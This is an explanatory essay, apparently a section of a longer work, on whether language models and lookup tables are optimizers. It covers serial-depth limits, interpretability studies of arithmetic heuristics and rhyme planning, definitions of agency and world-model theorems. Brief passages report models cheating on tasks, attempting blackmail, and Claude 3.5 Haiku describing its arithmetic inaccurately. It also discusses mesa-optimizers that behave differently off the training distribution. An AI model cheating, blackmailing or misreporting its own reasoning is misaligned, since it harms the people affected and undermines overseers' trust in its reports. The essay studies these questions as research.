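A language model is also a trained policy. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In March 2026, niplav, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, proposed that such a model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are short computations, or circuits, instead of finished answers. The model runs through its layers once to produce each token, and according to niplav, it selects a few of its many circuits in that pass and combines their results.

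niplav wanted to explain a surprise. Someone in 2019 who heard how capable the models of 2026 would be might well have predicted nearly uncontrollable optimizers that pursue their goals relentlessly. Current models do sometimes cheat on their tasks, but they mostly do not behave like that. A lookup table could also be capable without being relentless, but a full table of conversations is far too large to exist. A table of circuits could be much smaller, because one circuit serves many inputs and circuits can work together.

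### The argument from limited depth

The depth of a computation is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. niplav roughly estimated this depth for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Multiplying by one of its large matrices means adding up 12,288 products at a time, which takes 14 rounds if the additions happen in pairs. Every pass runs the same few hundred multiplications in sequence, so the number of steps is fixed, as in the chess networks.

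*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a more careful count for Google's Gemma 3 models. One pass takes at most 4,490 sequential steps in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. The paper allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. This excludes tables like Block's, which list the right output for every input and would give any function a fairly shallow circuit.

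On niplav's account, a model compensates for its limited depth by having many circuits. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, provided that few features are active at once. This is called superposition, and networks can also perform computations this way. niplav cites a proof that a network of width $d$ can emulate certain circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate such a circuit with a width of a million. niplav admits that this may not be enough, because the number of situations a model could face grows exponentially with the length of the text.

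The step that selects the circuits must also be shallow, so it can use only features that the model can detect in parallel. niplav thinks this fits how models tackle problems. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to build a more complicated one. niplav adds that when models have tried blackmail or cheating, they have seemed opportunistic, without carefully hiding what they had done or making it part of a larger plan.

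However, limited depth does not rule out search within a pass. Finding the highest of 1,000 scores takes only ten rounds of pairwise comparisons, and a wide network could compute all the scores at the same time. The limit instead restricts how often the model can revise its candidates based on earlier results.

### Predictions for alignment, and objections

If niplav is right, alignment is easier than many people feared. A powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong objective may find unwanted extreme solutions, but a small circuit has little power to find anything. Ordinary training on human feedback could then strengthen the good circuits and weaken or delete the bad ones. niplav guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them. The main danger would be that developers use too little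 computing power for this training. niplav calls the guess extremely speculative. The quadrillion figure may also be too high, since the parameters have to specify every circuit, so a network can hardly contain more independent circuits than parameters.

For capabilities, niplav expects the gains from training to level off, or to come with losses in abilities that are hard to measure. The largest doubt concerns written reasoning, in which a model writes a long text for its own use before it answers. niplav concedes that this allows far more sequential computation and might make the whole proposal irrelevant. Another open question is whether the optimization has only moved into the training process, and whether the danger lies there.

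Several commenters accepted the description but not the conclusions. One dispute was about how much information a model carries from one token to the next. niplav estimated that a token carries about ten bits and compared a reasoning model to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears what the previous ones said, thinks for a second and adds a word. Commenters replied that attention passes on far more than the words. While processing a new token, a model can read internal results from all the earlier ones, which in GPT-3 means about 2.4 million stored numbers per token. A decision made in an early layer at one token is therefore available to later layers at every following token, even if it never appears in the output.

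The commenters are right about memory, but attention does not remove the depth limit, because it carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that information from the last layers can return to the first only through the token the model writes.

A stronger objection to the optimistic conclusion is that small circuits can combine into almost any program, just as logic gates do. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is a search made of simple steps, none of which is a search on its own. Even if safety training could inspect every circuit, it would test only the combinations that came up in training. One commenter also asked what it would mean for a circuit to be aligned if all it does is add numbers or recall a fact.

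### Evidence for stored heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test because a model could store the answers, learn the school method or do something in between. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and concluded that the models use an in-between method, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics".

Most of Nikankin and colleagues' detailed results are for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. When the model is given 226 − 68, one of its neurons responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little support for a set of possible answers, and 158 receives the most support in total. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to get the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule of this kind.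 When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, average accuracy on the problems it applies to fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The rules are much more compact than a plain table of sums up to 1,000, which would need about half a million entries. Unlike the school method, they do not guarantee a correct result. Nikankin and colleagues caution that people chose the categories of rules, and that models which process numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

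The AI company Anthropic reported similar findings for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, in its Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another contains what the researchers call a "lookup table" feature, which responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do, rather than these two pathways.

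The same feature is also active in texts that contain no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's year is its volume number plus 1959. This supports niplav's idea of reusable circuits, but it also means that an entry in this "table" can apply in contexts that look very different.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models reuse the same neurons when arithmetic problems are posed as equations, word problems and Python code. They found a small set of neurons that matters in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions. This shows that the models take their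 answers from the same neurons in each format. The high success rate is less surprising than it sounds, because the copied activity may already contain the answer.

Heuristics can also replace a calculation that the task seems to require. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a person would convert both to the same unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such questions and found that accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close. They also fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model would favor one answer. The table shows the share of the variation that each formula explained for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Close pairs differ by a factor of at most about 1.6.

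| Information in the formula | All pairs of lengths | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two lengths | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

For close pairs, two crude cues, the size of the number and the size of the unit, explain most of the model's preference, and the true lengths explain almost none of it. In the example, the larger number favors 110 cm and the larger unit favors 1.2 m, so the answer depends on how much weight each cue gets. Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's internal representation of these two cues, which shifted its answers more effectively than changing the alternatives they tried.

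*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a broader claim about behavior, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should therefore predict failure better for models than for people, as with chess under slightly altered rules. The theory is hard to test without a measure of similarity that does not depend on whether the model succeeds. It also describes only whether a model succeeds, not how, so a model that had learned to search internally, but only for common tasks, would fit it equally well.

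### Evidence for planning within a pass

The best-known evidence against this view comes from poetry. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

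When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The intervention worked only at the line break. But the Transformer Circuits Thread study found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the method misses some plans.

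This also illustrates the commenters' point about attention. The model forms the plan in one pass, and the passes for the following words can read it even though it appears nowhere in the text.

Three studies from 2026 looked for such plans in openly available models and reached different conclusions. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal numbers between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at the end of a new first line. After one first line ending in "brick", the model had originally continued with "enduring every trick". With the difference added, it wrote "enduring sun and rain".

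They also removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model complete the rest. It used the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the middle of the line did set up its ending.

In most of these models, though, the change worked only at the last word of the first line, where it is much like replacing the word itself. A model without a plan could look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set a stricter standard. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word and also shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word.

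One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Continuing with "an" requires planning, though only one word ahead, because the model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them in failed cases made it more likely.

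In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead. Features that signal the approaching end of the line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the stored rhyme, the larger models often switched to the new one, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better than the original words did.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. The paper studies Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal numbers at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those numbers with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its completions. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word itself. In Gemma-3-27B,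 five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break.

The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of poems, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Studies that only read out information about future words can therefore overstate planning. Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break in this way, since a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B did not.

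Like the experiments on Leela's network, none of these demonstrates internal search. "Rabbit" and "habit" are two candidates, but nobody has found a step that scores them against an objective. The models tested are also much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, and in most of the families tested, larger models were better at planning ahead.

### Written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can propose an approach, test it on a small case, find an error, drop the approach and try another, which it cannot do in a single pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the reasoning. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the bound on these steps for the largest Gemma 3 model rises from 11,662 to about 117 million. This is search by any ordinary standard, even if a few stored heuristics produce each token.

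For this reason, the most impressive results of 2026 are weak evidence about what a single pass contains. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model reasoned at length before it reached its solution. The result is still evidence that systems built from shallow passes can handle unfamiliar tasks.

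Written reasoning also gives people something to inspect, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the model's design. A model that fed its internal states back to itself without turning them into words could carry out equally long computations that nobody could read.

### Turning reasoning back into reflex

Developers can train a model to directly give answers that it first reached through long reasoning. The model works through many problems in writing, often several times each. A program keeps the answers that most attempts reached, deletes the reasoning, and trains the model on the problems and answers alone. Like the chess networks that learned from Stockfish, the model learns by regression, but it supplies its own solved examples.

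Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, took several methods that use extra written steps and retrained a model to answer without those steps. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of a list of words, retraining raised accuracy without extra steps from 30% to 98%. It failed for step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems, where the retrained model could not match the accuracy reached with written steps.

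A more gradual method preserves more of a model's accuracy. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber started with models that wrote out every step, then removed the steps bit by bit during training. GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any intermediate results, with accuracy of up to 99%. Ordinary training on the answers alone failed beyond four digits. On school mathematics problems, a model with seven billion parameters solved just over half without written steps, compared with about two thirds when it wrote them out.

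Depth may explain part of this pattern. Multiplication takes many steps on paper, but it fits into a shallow circuit because a computer can form the partial products at the same time and add them in a few rounds. In other tasks, each step seems to depend on the result of the one before. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time have no low-depth circuits of reasonable size, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning under uncertainty is one of them. If the conjectures hold, no amount of training could enable a model to solve arbitrarily large problems of that kind in one pass.

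A model can still memorize the answers to specific hard problems. After training on the solution to the unit distance problem, it might recall that solution immediately, but this cached response might not help it solve the next open problem. Answering immediately also omits the written steps, which might have exposed a mistake. If the model can still reason in writing, however, it can build on what it now answers immediately and get further than before, and developers can then train it on the new answers.

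## Whether these systems count as optimizers

It is hard to tell whether a language model searches within a single pass. It is easier to tell with an endgame table, because anyone can read the file, the program that uses it and the program that filled it in. People can still disagree about whether the table is an optimizer, because they define the word differently. The structural definition requires internal search, while the outcome definition requires reliable steering toward a target. Three other proposals define agents, a category that overlaps heavily with optimizers. Their tests are whether a policy would change if its actions had different effects, whether something like an agent took part in producing the system, and whether a goal describes the behavior more briefly than a list of responses.

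### How much comparison counts as search

Read literally, the structural definition covers endgame programs, ACAS X and two of Ruoss and colleagues' three chess players (those that use action values and state values), because each goes through a set of options and picks the one that scores best. The third chess player, the behavioral cloning network, gives a probability to each of 1,968 moves and plays the most probable, so a very literal reader could count it too, along with most image classifiers.

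Requiring a minimum number of candidates would not help, since the cloning network ranks far more moves than an endgame program does. Requiring at least two steps of look-ahead would exclude all of these programs, but it is hard to say why two steps should count as search and one should not. The literal reading also makes the classification depend on how the data is stored. Anyone can turn a table of distances into a table of moves by making all the comparisons in advance and storing the winners. Only a program using the first table would then count as an optimizer, even though both tables produce the same games.

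The programs differ in whether they predict the results of their actions. The endgame program and the player that relies on state values both use the rules of chess to work out where each move leads, so they have a model of their actions, though they use it only one move ahead. ACAS X in flight looks up a cost for each advisory without predicting the next state, and the action-value network scores a move without first making it on a board.

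John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, uses a narrower idea of search in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He writes that listing actions and evaluating their consequences is only "brute-force search". He defines a search process as a largely separate part of a system that takes in a problem or goal and outputs a plan. An endgame program doesn't meet this definition because it has no input for a different goal. The first-move matrix for road maps takes in any destination and outputs a route, but it only retrieves answers, so an input for goals isn't enough to show that a system searches.

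It is also unclear whether a stored score is a represented objective. A distance to checkmate of 14 ranks a position, but it is a result of optimization and applies to only one objective. Making the program play for stalemate instead of checkmate would require recomputing the table, while a search program would need only a new rule for scoring finished games.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, where an "actor" chooses actions by the scores that a "critic" gives them. It models the actor as pursuing high scores from the critic, and only the critic as trying to match the actual reward. An endgame table plays the critic's role. If a bug listed a drawn position as one move from checkmate, the program would head for that position. The comparison of moves therefore optimizes the stored numbers, which lead to checkmate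 only because they were computed correctly.

### The table or the table with its surroundings

The outcome definition avoids these questions. It counts any table that steers well in the situations it covers, but only as part of a larger system. A disk with 18.4 terabytes of chess tables doesn't move toward any goal until a program reads it and somebody plays against the program. The optimizing system consists of the table, the program, the board and the opponent.

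Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition of an optimizing system leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint suggested looking at what can redirect the system, but they point out that changing almost any part of it changes the outcome. Editing the table would change the result of a chess game, but so would giving the opponent an extra queen. A defender can reply that the definition was never meant to single out an agent. In that case, the table is part of an optimizing system, but the definition doesn't determine whether the table itself is an optimizer.

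ACAS X fits Flint's definition less well than the chess tables do, because Flint's systems move toward a small set of configurations, while ACAS X keeps two aircraft out of a small set and lets them go almost anywhere else. A chess network fits the definition only when it plays opponents it can usually beat. Barnett's lander fits well, with red ground as the target.

### Policies that would have been different

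Kenton and colleagues count something as an agent if it would have followed a different policy in a world where its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. It slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability

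$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice made the mouse slip three quarters of the time, the two numbers would trade places, and a mouse that knew about the ice would go left. To test for agency, an experimenter changes how the world works, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing actions is different.

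A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by this test, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

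The collision avoidance table fails this test on its own, because it would stay the same if pilots responded differently. Its makers would compute new values for it, so the table and its makers together pass. A universal plan also fails on its own, but it passes together with Schoppers's planner, with no human maker needed. The planner builds the plan from descriptions of what each action does, and would build a different plan from different descriptions.

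Two kinds of table do better than this, the first of which stores distances. Suppose a robot that solves the 2×2×2 cube develops a fault that swaps two commands, so that each turns the other's face. A table of turns now gives wrong commands. But a program with stored distances and a corrected list of what each command does can compare the states the commands now lead to. It still solves the cube in the fewest possible turns, because the swap doesn't change any of the distances. The program adapts as long as its stored distances stay correct.

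The second kind of table, like Block's, uses the whole history as its index. A table that copies a mouse that can learn has an entry for every sequence of trials. If the ice became more slippery, the table would start sending the mouse left after the same number of trials as the real mouse would need. The policies that clearly fail are those whose inputs contain no information about the change. A language model also has frozen weights, but if a user writes in the prompt that a button now does something else, the model will often act accordingly.

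Barnett's lander raises a different problem. Its training would have produced other rules if the thrusters had worked differently, so the lander counts as an optimizer when considered together with its training. But the training was meant to make it land on the landing pad, and it flies to red ground instead, so the goal inferred from its training doesn't predict where it goes.

### Agent-like structure in a system's history

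In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that "agent-like architecture" could mean a goal, a world model and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. In the longer version of his conjecture, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to somebody's attention. This version allows for a giant lookup table, which otherwise seems to be an easy counterexample.

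The last possibility covers a short program that prints every possible table. It does not search, and one of its tables will behave like an agent, but someone has to find that table among the others. For the 2×2×2 cube, with nine turns to choose from in each of 3,674,160 states, it takes

$$3{,}674{,}160\times\log_2 9\approx 11.6\text{ million}$$

bits to specify one table. The finished table takes up 14.7 million bits, so pointing to it is nearly as much work as writing it out.

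All these tables and networks had such a history. Writers composed Block's table, and Stockfish searches supplied the training data for Ruoss and colleagues' networks. The conjecture is only that agent-like behavior implies such a history. Having a designer does not make something agent-like, since a bottle cap has one too.

Garrabrant said that the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful. A commenter illustrated one difficulty with the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. Evolution found the routine, so the claim holds if evolution counts as a search that uses a world model. Garrabrant wanted to include evolution, but suspected that evolution alone might not produce much beyond wasp-like behavior. Broadening these terms brings the claim closer to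 the truism that reliable success requires information from somewhere.

Wentworth wants a proof of a stronger result, that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process itself. Commenters suggested counterexamples, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough and a script that takes over computers through an unknown security flaw. Others replied that the script isn't robust, because it works only until somebody fixes the flaw. They also appealed to history, as Garrabrant does, saying that the script would hardly exist without a programmer.

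Another commenter doubted that a world model and a search process have to be separate parts. The commenter argued that for any agent that separates them, one could write a program that mixes them and produces the same plans, though it would generally need more computation.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tries to state the problem precisely enough to be proved or disproved. The working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to select among those results. By this description, an endgame program is a very small agent, since it looks one move ahead and chooses the move with the lowest distance.

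Altair imagines running every possible policy in every environment of some class and keeping those that perform well. These would include lookup tables, because a table can reproduce the behavior of any successful policy. Altair suggests removing the tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations, or by adding environments for which the table has no rows. The hope is that as policies run longer, perform better and have shorter descriptions, the remaining ones must have more and more agent structure, but Altair says this is not even a conjecture yet because most of its terms are undefined.

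Neither filter removes every search-free policy. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, where following the left wall always leads to the exit. Chapman's 152-gate block-stacker and a list of rules for checkmating with king and rook are also brief and reliable, and they do little or no searching. Altair therefore requires a diverse class of environments. Nobody knows how diverse the class must be before such rules stop working.

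### Goals as short descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes different stances people can take to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what serves those desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers the intentional stance justified if it gives better predictions than the physical stance.

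Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for it. An observer who starts out undecided calculates how probable the observed behavior is under a weighted mixture of all device descriptions, $M_d$, and under a mixture of all agent descriptions, $M_g$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

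$$\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

In the general version, each extra bit in a device's description halves its weight, so when two descriptions predict equally well, the shorter one gets more weight.

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The triangle could be an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons, or a device that chooses its direction from the cell in front of it and its last move. Those inputs allow 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favored by odds of hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was favored by more than 900 to one. The agent description was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because an aimless device would have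 been unlikely to get there at all.

Orseau and colleagues note that the intentional stance can still suit a purely reactive system. Their example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without tree search. Describing the network by its weights takes far longer than saying "it wants to win at the game of go". Chess networks, endgame tables and ACAS X can also be described much more briefly by their goals than by their contents. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". Barnett's lander is also borderline, although it would look like an agent to an observer who, as in the grid world, considered only devices that react to the adjacent cell.

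A description of a chess program in terms of its goal of winning is short, but an observer who uses it to predict a move has to find a winning move, which may take an enormous amount of computation. If computing time is ignored, a device description can also be short, because it can include a program that works out the best action for a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore discuss weights that also depend on computing time. Whether the endgame table looks like an agent then depends partly on how much computation the observer can do.

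The test can also give different results for different parts of one system's behavior. When a language model compares lengths, "it picks the longer one" predicts its answers fairly well on easy comparisons. On close comparisons, the two crude cues that Sasaki and colleagues identified predict its answers far better than the true lengths do, so the device description is much better there.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The description of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that citing a goal cannot shorten it. The test also considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent if the rock perfectly blocks a pipe. The same behavior also fits many combinations of a goal and a world model, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. If ACAS X delays an alert, an observer could suppose that it penalizes alerts heavily or that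 it expects the aircraft to drift apart. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the tests to each case. The changed-effects column covers the policy without its maker, and the steering column covers the policy together with its surroundings.

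| Case | Searches for a represented objective | Steers toward a target | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Agent-like structure in its origin | Goal is the shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's conversation table | No | As well as its writers would | If the conversation reveals the change | Yes, the writers | Yes |
| Endgame table of distances | Only if one step is enough | Yes, from won positions | If the distances stay correct | Yes, programmers and their program | Yes |
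| Universal plan for three blocks | No | Yes | No | Yes, the planner | About equal |
| ACAS X | Only if one step is enough | Weakly, by avoiding collisions | No | Yes, engineers and their program | Yes |
| Chess network, most probable move | Unknown | Against weaker opponents | No | Yes, a search program | Yes |
| Chess network, highest action value | If one step is enough, otherwise unknown | Against weaker opponents | No | Yes, a search program | Yes |
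| Barnett's lander | No | Yes, toward red ground | No | Yes, but with another target | About equal |
| Language model, single pass | Unknown | Depends on the task | Sometimes, if the prompt explains it | Yes, training and human writers | Depends on the task |

### What success at many goals requires

Since Altair's post, researchers have proved more about world models than about planning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. The world has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probability $p$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed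 with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. The theorem states that the policy alone then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability, with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.8, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 subgoals gives an estimate that is off by at most 0.06. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate gives about the same accuracy if its goals have 1,001 subgoals.

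The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than $k$ times. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore raises its right arm when $k$ is 2 and its left arm when $k$ is 3. Someone who sees only this switch can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range.

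The result requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. They argue that a well-known theorem from 1970, which supposedly shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a policy that always takes the same action.

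A policy that meets many goals need not plan, because a lookup table can satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues' experiments used a world with 20 states and 5 actions, which has $20\times5\times20=2{,}000$ transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per bet and 50 values of $k$ for each probability, there are 100,000 either-or goals. For each goal, the table needs one entry per starting state for the first action and then one entry per state, because the best policy after that keeps returning to $s$ and taking action $a$. That is about four million entries in total. The table would contain an accurate world model in the theorem's sense without searching. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

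Most of the systems in the table above have only one goal, so the theorem does not apply to them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information a policy provides about its world if it is optimal for a single reward function, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. For someone who initially knows nothing about the effects of the actions, the policy provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For a world with as many states and actions as the 2×2×2 cube, this is the same 11.6 million bits needed to pick one table from all possible ones. A full list of where each turn leads from each state would take about 720 million bits, so a policy for one goal contains only a small part of a world model. The result is the same whether the policy is a table or a search program.

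Stored scores can reveal more about the world than stored actions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that the scores for a single goal are enough to recover a finite world without chance, provided the rewards distinguish all its states. Distances to checkmate don't distinguish all chess positions, since thousands are equally far from mate. The endgame program gets the moves from the rules of chess in its code. For worlds with chance, such as the model behind ACAS X, the paper's guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

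Other researchers have weakened the original theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and do not see the whole state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. This weaker requirement matters because *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be equally reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. Nayebi also shows that an agent with incomplete observations must remember whatever distinguishes situations with clearly different prospects. None of these results solves Wentworth's problem, because he wants to know how a system is built and gives "no credit" to proofs that it merely behaves as if it had a model.

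### Which disagreements are about words

People who call these tables optimizers can point out that an outside observer could not tell a complete table from the planner it replaced. The table wins the same games, recovers from the same disturbances and does the same damage if its goal is bad. A definition that excludes such tables could lead people to overlook dangerous systems, as Barnett and Shah feared.

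Those who would not call these systems optimizers can argue that the word "optimizer" should identify what has to change for the result to change. Someone who wants different advice from ACAS X has to go back to the model and the program that computed the table, because the optimization took place there and the aircraft carries only the results. A definition that includes everything that reliably reaches a particular state also includes a ball rolling into a valley, which does not take another route if its path is blocked.

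For an endgame table, the two sides disagree only about whether to use the word "optimizer". They agree on what the file contains, how a program computed it, which positions it wins and where it has no entries, and they make the same predictions whatever they call it. The dispute over whether a one-step comparison is search is also about wording, as is much of the disagreement about whether Richens and colleagues found a world model "in" the agent. Richens and colleagues mean that one can calculate the model from the policy, while Wentworth means a distinct part of the system.

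For chess networks and language models, there is also the factual question of whether any part of the network scores several lines of play or several possible sentences against a common standard. Better experiments could settle it. Another open question is whether a compact policy can succeed across a very wide range of environments without planning. Chapman's block-stacker succeeds in about $10^{56}$ arrangements, but all of them belong to a single task. No one has yet proved that such a policy must fail when tasks are varied enough, or found a counterexample, and Altair would find either result equally exciting.

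## Where the difference from search shows, on and off the training distribution

Two policies that choose the same action in every situation that comes up in training get the same score there, because their actions lead to the same situations with the same probabilities. Even if one searches and the other reads from a table, a test limited to those situations can't distinguish them by their actions.

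In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe training as repeatedly halving the set of possible policies. Training is "unable to distinguish between" the policies that remain at the end, and these may behave very differently off the training distribution. On the training maps of Barnett's lander, for instance, heading for red ground and heading for the flags produce the same flights.

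Real tests are weaker still, because they only sample the situations. If two policies differ only in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of missing it.

### Memory, time and what training selects

Even where two policies act alike, they can differ in cost. A table spends memory and search spends time. The table also takes time to prepare, so it pays off only with enough use. If preparation takes $C$ seconds, a search $s$ seconds and a lookup $l$ seconds, the table saves time overall after

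$$\frac{C}{s-l}$$

uses. For the European road network in Bast and colleagues' survey, the complete table would break even after about 237,000 queries, if anyone had room to store it.

Program length and running time may decide which kind of policy training produces, since the score alone does not. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favors search. For a single long maze, a list of every turn in the solution takes a lot of space, while a program that can solve any maze may be short. A training procedure that favors short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it has used only one maze. A penalty on running time disfavors search. Hubinger and colleagues even conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

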